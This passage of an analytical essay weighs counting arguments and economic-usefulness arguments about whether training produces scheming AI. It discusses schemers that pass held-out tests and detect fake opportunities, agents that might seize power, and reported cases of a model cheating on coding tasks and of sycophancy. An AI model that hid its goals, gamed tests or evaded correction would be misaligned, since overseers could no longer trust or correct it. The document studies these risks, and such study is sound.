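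The argument assumes that the model is capable of long-term planning and deception. Byrnes agrees that counting gives evidence against a network having those abilities, but says that anyone discussing powerful AI has already assumed them. He also concedes that deception takes extra computation, because a schemer has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. This makes schemers less likely if training favours programs that run quickly, though he suspects the effect could be tiny. He agrees that counting provides negligible evidence of danger if there are other reasons to think that scheming isn't a realistic possibility for a given system.

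### Whether a network has a place for its goal

In Byrnes's example, the program has a separate place for the goal, which random bits can fill. Belrose and Pope had argued against this picture in their essay. They considered the philosopher Michael Huemer's weaker form of the principle of indifference, which applies only to whatever explains everything else. If an AI has a "goal slot" that drives its behaviour, one might apply the principle to its goals but not to its behaviour, and the parody would then not undermine the argument for scheming.

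They think training is unlikely to produce such a slot. A planner that can take on any goal has to keep information that is useless for its present one, so it is usually more efficient to learn the task and the motivation together. In their view, a network learns many habits that depend on the situation, and a "goal" is a convenient summary of them. Belrose later described this part of the argument as a fallback, needed only if some form of the principle holds.

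Carlsmith objects that goals explain some behaviour in the ordinary way. For example, he buys a plane ticket because he wants to go to New York and represents that aim to himself. He agrees that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models had goals only in a loose sense, but models that plan as people do would have goals in a stronger sense.

The fine-tuning experiments offer some support to both sides. Training on bad advice pushed models towards familiar malicious characters rather than a random aim, so a language model's possible goals seem far from equally likely. But the same few features affected the model's behaviour on many unrelated subjects, which resembles a shared source of motivation more than a collection of separate habits.

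### What is left for counting to do

In a later review of the essay, Zack M. Davis objected to much of its philosophy but at first thought its core point was extremely important. He lowered his rating sharply after reading Byrnes's comment. He acknowledged that he had been assuming a preference for programs that run quickly, and said he needed to think more about deception. But he still asked what the counting adds once one weights goals by their simplicity.

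Counting outcomes works for a lottery because every ticket has the same chance of winning. Davis contrasts this with a biased coin that has come up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible guess about the coin's bias is wrong, but one can still be confident that the probability of heads is close to 0.6 (a standard calculation gives a range of about 0.57 to 0.63). The number of wrong answers doesn't matter when the data make most of them very improbable.

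Belrose made a similar point in the original discussion. She said the correct calculation uses the distribution from which a network's starting parameters are drawn. She said she wouldn't call this a counting argument, but accepted that this might be a matter of terminology.

Davis also cites the repaired CoinRun agent, which learned to go for the coin even though a huge number of strange rules also fit its training levels. Another commenter replied that under any reasonable model of a network's biases, unwanted ways of generalising still greatly outweigh the wanted ones. Davis asked why this argument wouldn't also rule out image classifiers, speech synthesis and assistants that follow instructions in languages that weren't in their instruction training. He doesn't conclude that alignment is easy, because the simplest way to generalise may not be the one people want.

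Byrnes replies that the CoinRun agent was far too limited to scheme. Its strange rules were like the memorising program because each needed extra detail to fit the training levels. The experiment is good evidence that training avoids such rules, but it doesn't show what training would do with a model that could fit every level by pretending.

The argument resumed on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, with a post that used Bertrand's paradox against counting arguments. The post compared a count of goals to a flat map on which Greenland looks nearly as large as Africa, because the proportions depend on how one draws the map. A critic replied that friendly goals make up a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any way of dividing them up. He imagined every possible setting of a huge transformer's weights. Some settings would make it superintelligent, but he expected a vanishingly small fraction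 of those to make it friendly.

The author answered with an analogy. Of all the sets of DNA that could produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, very few would give it legs, but evolution produces legs easily. The share of possibilities with a given trait is therefore little guide to the outcome until one knows how the selection works. Their views were close by the end. The author accepted that counts are some evidence, but weaker evidence the further they are from how developers actually train models. The critic thought that almost all the work needed was to find out how the details of training change the initial odds.

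### What one failed count shows about another

Carlsmith offered a different reply, which doesn't depend on a formal prior. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Without knowing his tastes, one would think he quite likely went to a Chinese restaurant (about 91%, if every restaurant were equally likely). Suppose also that Bob had a choice of 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room on a free afternoon last week, and he played golf. Counting the options would have led to the wrong prediction about the afternoon, but Carlsmith doesn't think this should change one's view about the restaurant much.

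He thinks it was likewise reasonable to expect overfitting before anyone had trained large networks. Learning that SGD doesn't overfit barely changes how uncertain one is about scheming, unless overfitting and scheming have something in common.

The analogy probably understates the evidence. Bob chose the rarer option once, whereas networks have learned the rarer kind of function on a great many tasks. If Bob regularly chose the rarer option in shops, cinemas and holidays, it would be reasonable to stop using counts to predict his choices, but not to conclude that he avoids Chinese restaurants. That conclusion would require knowing what his other choices had in common and whether Chinese restaurants lack it.

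Belrose and Pope rejected the counting argument for scheming and put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Matthew Barnett agreed that both counting arguments were weak but thought it was too early for such confidence. He found it more plausible that developers might accidentally reward scheming in training. If an argument for scheming is flawed, the probability of scheming still depends on the other evidence and need not be near zero.

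### Goals that look the same in training

The parody works because anyone can check its conclusion. An overfitted network gets held-out examples wrong, so test accuracy reveals whether training produced one. A competent schemer gets them right, because it treats a held-out question from the training source as one more question on which to look good. Bayes' rule makes the difference precise:

odds of a schemer after the test = odds before × P(results if a schemer) / P(results if not)

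If both kinds of model would score 95%, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however many questions there are. The questions would expose only a schemer that was careless enough to slip up. If it did so once in 1,000 questions on average and a non-schemer never did, 1,000 questions without a slip would cut the odds to about 37% of their earlier value.

Success at fitting functions therefore provides no direct evidence for one goal over another when both lead to the same answers. Belrose and Pope discuss a similar ambiguity about frogs, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor used to attack the theory of natural selection. Evolution can't select for frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at small black dots if the dots are nearly always flies. Belrose and Pope reply that the ambiguity doesn't matter as long as the frog behaves correctly in every situation it is likely to meet.

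That is a good answer when the model is used in conditions like those it was trained in. But a schemer, by definition, behaves differently when it gets a real chance to pursue its own goal, and such a chance may never have come up in training. Someone who accepts their view that goals are only patterns of behaviour still needs to know what the model would do if it got that chance.

Held-out accuracy could still be indirect evidence if it revealed a general bias that also disfavours schemers. Carlsmith asks what that bias would be. It could be a preference for behaving the same way on training and test inputs, but a schemer pursues the same goal on both. If it is a preference for simplicity, it disfavours schemers only if they are less simple than non-schemers, which the two sides dispute. Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning a schemer needs matters more than any advantage from a simpler goal.

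Belrose and Pope suggest that spectral bias makes scheming less likely, because a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could get away with something. This is a real consideration, but language models can learn abrupt switches quite easily. For example, the model trained on harmless facts about Hitler switched persona depending on the format of the question. But that format was an obvious cue and appeared in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how easily a model would learn to respond to a subtle one.

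### Evidence that could separate the goals

Researchers could get more direct evidence by comparing goals while keeping performance in training the same, as Soligo and Turner's team did for narrow and general misalignment. They could compare a model trained to pursue a hidden goal with one trained to be honest, provided both gave the same answers in training. If the honest solution fitted the data with a much smaller change to the parameters, that would be evidence that training favours it. However, a schemer that arose naturally might work differently from the artificial one, so the result might not apply to it.

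The order of learning could matter too. Carlsmith points out that counting and simplicity arguments both ignore the path that SGD takes through the possible models. His report also considers a model that picks up a goal before it understands its training and later starts to scheme to protect that goal. Researchers could look for this by checking whether copies of a model saved during training show stable aims before the model can reason about how developers might change them. If the model were already reliably helpful by then, the number of other goals that could have led to scheming would matter much less.

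Behavioural tests would need an equivalent of the moved coin in CoinRun. The CoinRun agent didn't detect that it was being tested, but a schemer might. A test therefore has to offer what looks like a real opportunity to misbehave, and good behaviour is informative only to the extent that the model couldn't detect that the opportunity was fake.

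## The argument from economic usefulness

It is hard to build a test that gives a model a convincing opportunity to misbehave, but people use neural networks every day in situations that nobody set up as a test. Belrose and Pope treat the networks' success in everyday use as evidence about what training produces. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, straight after the parody about overfitting, they write that deep learning has a strong bias towards networks that "generalize the way humans want— otherwise, it wouldn't be economically useful".

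Elsewhere, the essay claims more cautiously that networks almost always learn real patterns, which carry over imperfectly to unseen test data. That claim is about test accuracy, and the experiments with image classifiers support it well. The sentence about usefulness is a stronger claim because it also concerns what people want. If it is right, the commercial record of deep learning is evidence about goals as well as accuracy.

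### The premises

Belrose and Pope put the argument in a single sentence. Spelled out, it seems to be this:

1. Deep learning is economically useful.
2. A network is economically useful only if it gives people the results they want on new inputs.
3. Most functions that fit the training data don't give those results, so without a strong bias towards the ones that do, training would almost never produce a useful network.
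4. Therefore, deep learning has a strong bias towards networks that generalise the way people want.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, and the earlier experiments support premise 3. A learner that picked uniformly at random among the functions that fit its examples would almost never learn to add. Premise 2 is the weak one, because a product can be worth buying even if it often fails to do what people want.

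In an invented example, a coding assistant completes 80% of the tasks people give it. Each success saves 30 minutes, and the user spends 5 minutes checking every result, so the average saving is 0.8 × 30 − 5 = 19 minutes per task. If one task in 1,000 goes wrong in a way the user doesn't notice, and the damage later takes 100 hours to repair, the average saving falls by 6 minutes to 13. If somebody other than the buyer has to repair the damage, the buyer's saving is still 19 minutes.

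Usefulness therefore shows that a network does what people want often enough on the inputs they usually give it, and that the people who pay for it can tolerate its mistakes. Usefulness is only weak evidence against rare, expensive failures, and almost no evidence against failures that harm people who don't pay for the network.

Commercial statistics have the same limitation, because they do not count how often a network does something its users would object to if they knew about it. Revenue measures what customers are willing to pay, and user numbers show whether people keep coming back. Profits also depend on costs, so a network that did exactly what people wanted could lose money because it was too expensive to run.

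### Whether the bias follows people's wishes

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected in the discussion below the essay that the evidence doesn't support the claim. He thinks researchers understand the inductive biases of deep learning poorly, but that those biases almost certainly have nothing to do with human wishes as such. On his account, people have become fairly good at guessing how a network will generalise from particular data, and they choose the data accordingly.

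He imagined developers whose network doesn't generalise as they want. They suspect from its behaviour that the training data lack variety in two respects, so they collect new data that vary in both and train again. The network now works on new inputs. On his account the bias was the same both times, but the new data changed the simplest solution from an unwanted narrow rule to the one the developers wanted. The CoinRun agent, which learned to go for the coin once researchers had moved it in some of the training levels, fits this description well.

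Belrose replied that she and Pope were not appealing to telepathy or magic. She gave three reasons why networks would generalise as people want: people design the architectures to be good, human brains work on similar principles to deep learning, and people and networks share a world and learn from similar data.

Another commenter thought the point about architectures assumed away the problem, because people judge architectures by particular measures, such as test loss and scores on certain tasks, and a schemer could do well on all of them. Belrose wasn't sure that it could, and added that even if it could, that wouldn't make scheming likely. Design probably explains part of the match between networks and people's wishes, as Teney and colleagues suggested for ReLU, but only on the kinds of task people chose the design for.

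The same commenter objected to the comparison with brains, arguing that human brains are much more like other natural brains than like artificial networks, and that some natural brains, such as those of bears or human psychopaths, don't generalise in a way anyone would call good. Belrose answered that "similar" means little until one specifies a measure, and that she had meant that brains and networks both start out random and learn through many small, local changes. This similarity is real, but bear brains share it too. It might help explain why networks pick up many of the same patterns as people, but it gives little reason to expect them to share people's aims.

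Comparisons with people can also support the opposite conclusion. Belrose and Pope point out in the essay that a person's language cortex isn't merely pretending to model language in pursuit of a hidden objective, but whole people do sometimes pretend. One commenter mentioned test-takers, job-seekers and politicians, who often misrepresent themselves to get ahead. The reply was that a lookup table can also be under pressure to give good answers, so the comparison needs a shared mechanism, not just a shared pressure. This seems right, and it applies equally to reassuring comparisons with the brain. The job-seekers are still relevant to usefulness, because an employer can profit for years from the work of somebody who cares only about the salary.

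Shared data is probably the best of Belrose's three reasons, at least for language models. It would explain why the fine-tuned models generalised in ways that people recognise, though often not in the ways their developers intended.

### Routes home and cannon fire

Another commenter thought Kokotajlo had misread the claim, which was about evidence and not about human wishes *causing* networks to generalise well. On this reading, the usefulness of deep learning makes it more likely that this way of training gives people what they want in general, and not just on the tasks they have tried so far. The commenter compared this to someone's routes home from work, which are strongly biased towards being short because otherwise that person wouldn't take them.

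Kokotajlo accepted the example but still found the original claim misleading. He replied that, by the same reasoning, the laws of ballistics strongly bias projectiles towards hitting the targets people aim at, because otherwise guns would have no military use. But the laws of ballistics are the same wherever the target is, and guns are useful because gunners can predict where a shell will land and aim accordingly. Kokotajlo would accept a similar claim about deep learning, that developers can predict fairly well how networks will behave in a variety of situations and can design the training to suit. But he doubted that anyone understands deep learning nearly as well as gunners in 1850 understood their cannons.

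In Kokotajlo's extension of the routes example, the person plans to try a new route, and a friend gives specific reasons to think it will be very long. "My routes home are usually short" doesn't answer those reasons. Kokotajlo would give half credit for "I have a lot of experience in finding short routes", since experience is some evidence, but the person would still need to answer the friend's reasons.

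The ballistics comparison supports Belrose and Pope more than it might seem to, because nobody can aim a gun whose shells land at random. If developers can steer networks, the bias must be regular enough for them to learn how it behaves, and training must be able to reach the solutions they want with data they can collect. But gunners improve their aim by watching where the shells land, and developers likewise need to see how a network fails before they can correct it.

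Carlsmith's comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* suggests a way to decide between the two descriptions. He wanted any proposed bias to make predictions about networks that learn the wrong goal without scheming, as well as about scheming. If networks were biased towards whatever people want, the original CoinRun agent should have gone for the coin, but it went right instead. A bias towards simple solutions that fit the data fits its behaviour better, because going right was at least as simple as going for the coin. It also explains why changing the data changed the result.

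### A calculation with invented figures

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much economic usefulness can establish about deep learning. The table lists three hypotheses, each with an invented probability that deep learning would turn out to be economically useful if that hypothesis were true. The last two columns show the probability of each hypothesis after learning that deep learning *is* useful, for two different sets of prior probabilities.

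| Hypothesis | Probability of usefulness | Result if all three start equal | Result if they start at 10%, 60% and 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks generalise as intended everywhere | 0.9 | 52.9% | 15.8% |
| Networks generalise as intended only where people test and correct them | 0.8 | 47.0% | 84.2% |
| Training has no helpful bias | 0.001 | 0.06% | 0.05% |

Usefulness practically rules out the hypothesis that training has no helpful bias. That is enough to reject the overfitting parody's conclusion, which was the sentence's immediate purpose. But usefulness hardly separates the other two hypotheses. It raises the odds of "everywhere" against "only where people test and correct" by a factor of 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, so a person who began by thinking that networks need constant correction should still think so.

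Other figures would give other results, but for usefulness to be strong evidence for "everywhere", a network that behaved well only under testing and correction would have to be unlikely to sell. The coding assistant example suggests that such a network could sell very well, and a schemer could too.

Deep learning has succeeded in many fields, and many independent successes would be stronger evidence than one. If 20 successes were independent and each had the probabilities in the table, they would multiply the odds by 1.125²⁰, or about 10.5, a substantial increase. But each failure would halve the odds, because on the same figures a failure has a probability of 0.1 if networks generalise as intended everywhere and 0.2 if they do so only where people test and correct them. Three failures alongside the 20 successes would reduce the factor to about 1.3. The successes would also not be independent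 if they all came from the same practice of testing and correcting.

### Failures that disappear

This makes it important to count the failures, most of which never reach the market. Suppose 100 teams each train a network for a new product, and 30 of the networks generalise as intended. The other 70 teams abandon their networks or start again, so every product that goes on sale works. Somebody who looked only at those products would conclude that training always succeeds, although only 30% of first attempts succeeded.

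Revision has a similar effect. Suppose three natural rules fit a training set, only one of them is right, and training is equally likely to find each. If the developers can recognise a wrong rule and retrain whenever they get one, they have an 87% chance of getting the right rule within five attempts (1 − (2/3)⁵). They might do better by changing the data so that the wrong rules no longer fit. The finished product would reflect the developers' wishes very closely, even though the training procedure had no preference for the right rule.

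Selection can't explain everything, however. In the addition problem, functions that get most of the new sums right are so rare that people couldn't find one by trial and error. The bias has to reduce an enormous number of candidates to a handful before people can choose among them. So usefulness is strong evidence that training rules out absurd solutions, but much weaker evidence about which sensible ones it tends to produce.

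How well selection works also depends on how visible a failure is. Belrose and Pope describe an imaginary hospital planning system that generates many plans and picks the one it estimates is least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They expect it would tell staff to keep cleaning the surgical room and never operate. (They use the example to argue that an explicit internal objective needn't lead to scheming.) A hospital would stop using such a system almost at once. If the system instead recommended slightly too many cautious follow-up appointments, it might stay in use for years and count as a commercial success.

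Another commenter applied the idea of selection to overfitting. The first attempts at training networks presumably went wrong in various ways, including overfitting, and people then found techniques to prevent it. The commenter argued that deliberately solving one problem doesn't show that a different, unsolved problem won't arise. This seems mostly wrong for overfitting, because networks still generalised without regularisers and with many different training methods. The argument is more convincing for behaviour that matches people's intentions, since correction by contractors contributed a great deal to InstructGPT's usefulness as an assistant.

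### Inputs that nobody tested

The best reply is that people now use AI far beyond anything developers could have tested. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this point in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who predict in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI trained by present methods would kill everyone once it became powerful enough. Every day, millions of people use AI models in many different situations that never came up in training, often after giving the models new tools. Yet people rarely, if ever, catch a model plotting to kill everyone, though Barnett and colleagues think the book's theory would most naturally predict such plotting.

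Yudkowsky and Soares don't regard a model's friendliness as much evidence about its motives, because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could doubt anybody's motives in this way. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office could have many possible motives, including a plan to poison everyone, but such a plan is implausible without specific evidence.

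This reply is considerably stronger than the appeal to usefulness alone. If networks generalised as intended only on the exact inputs that people had tested, they would have failed once millions of users typed whatever they liked. The strictest version of "only where people test and correct" is therefore false. The reply does not rule out a looser version, in which networks behave as intended only on inputs that resemble the tested ones in the ways that affect the network's behaviour.

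Ordinary use is better evidence that a model is reliable when people are more likely to notice its failures. If people notice no failures in a million conversations of some kind, and would have noticed any that occurred, then the failure rate is below about three in a million with 95% confidence. If they would have noticed only one failure in 100, the limit rises to about three in 10,000. The conversations set no direct limit on the failure rate in kinds of situation that haven't come up, such as a real opportunity to escape human control. Applying the limit there would require an argument that the model behaves in those situations as it does in the ones that have come up.

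The cookie comparison relies on this kind of argument. People trust a colleague partly because they know a lot about human beings, including that people rarely poison each other even when they easily could. The dispute is over whether AI models deserve similar trust. Barnett and colleagues could fairly respond that models learn from human text and that their faults so far look human.

Barnett and colleagues discuss a list of such faults that Yudkowsky and Soares had offered as signs of alien motives. In the list, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update, and xAI's Grok made wildly antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues describe behaviour of this kind as harmful but rare, and as distinctly human rather than alien. They may well be right that it is human, but all three systems are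 commercial products, and their developers presumably wanted none of this behaviour. A product can evidently be commercially useful and still generalise in unintended ways, sometimes in the work that customers pay for.

Barnett and colleagues also write that language models became more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because OpenAI released models, observed problems and patched them in later versions, not because it discovered a key solution to alignment. This explanation is almost exactly the hypothesis that networks generalise as intended where people test and correct them. In OpenAI's case, millions of users did much of the testing.

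### When conditions change

Belrose and Kokotajlo disagreed about how far a model's good record in one set of conditions predicts its behaviour in another. Kokotajlo objected to the essay's claim that SGD only has to produce the right behaviour in likely situations, arguing that training selects for good behaviour only in *training* situations. Belrose thought the difference was unimportant in practice, because the shift from training to use is usually mild and developers keep training models on new data from use. She thought the distinction matters a lot only to someone who already believes that models are scheming.

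Kokotajlo replied with a hypothetical network trained to spot tanks in a forest. If all the training photographs with tanks were taken by day and all those without tanks by night, one would worry that the network had learned to detect daylight, even if there were no risk of scheming. The classifier that learned the positions of stars and moons is a real example of the same mistake. Kokotajlo also thought that future shifts would be far from mild. He expected companies to let AI agents do research on their own in large data centres, including work on their successors, and thought that such agents would eventually find real opportunities to seize power.

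Someone else applied the essay's claim to evolution. Natural selection favours creatures that leave descendants, and for most of human history people did. But at the time of the discussion, fertility had fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea and 1.0 in China. Belrose answered that the modern world was not a relevant scenario for evolution, which could not have prepared people for so dramatic a change. This answer defends evolution's record only in the conditions in which people evolved. Deep learning's record would then need the same restriction, and it would provide little evidence about conditions as new to AI models as modern life is to the human genome.

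Barnett and colleagues think that evolution is a poor comparison in any case. Natural selection acts on the genome, which does not contain what a person learns in life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter that determines a network's behaviour. They think human learning is a closer parallel. A child who grows up where everybody thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably come to agree.

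This is a good reason to expect networks' behaviour to follow their training more closely than people's behaviour follows natural selection. But although the child hears directly about lending at interest, the upbringing doesn't settle what the child will later think of a savings account that pays a yearly bonus instead of interest. The dispute over AI is about cases like that, which training leaves open.

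If correction accounts for much of the good record, it matters whether people will still be able to correct more powerful systems. Yudkowsky and Soares think people won't be able to. In their view, an AI is at first too weak to resist changes to its goals, but past some point its attempt to kill everyone would succeed. Methods that people could test only before that point would then have to work the first time they are needed. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp division. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to spend time in a similar position, able to resist control in some circumstances but not in others. People could then observe problems and correct them, as they did with cars and planes.

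Gradual progress of this kind would help a lot with systems that misbehave clumsily, because developers would see the early attempts. It would help much less with a schemer, because developers would see no failures to correct and customers would find the schemer as useful as a system that shared their aims.
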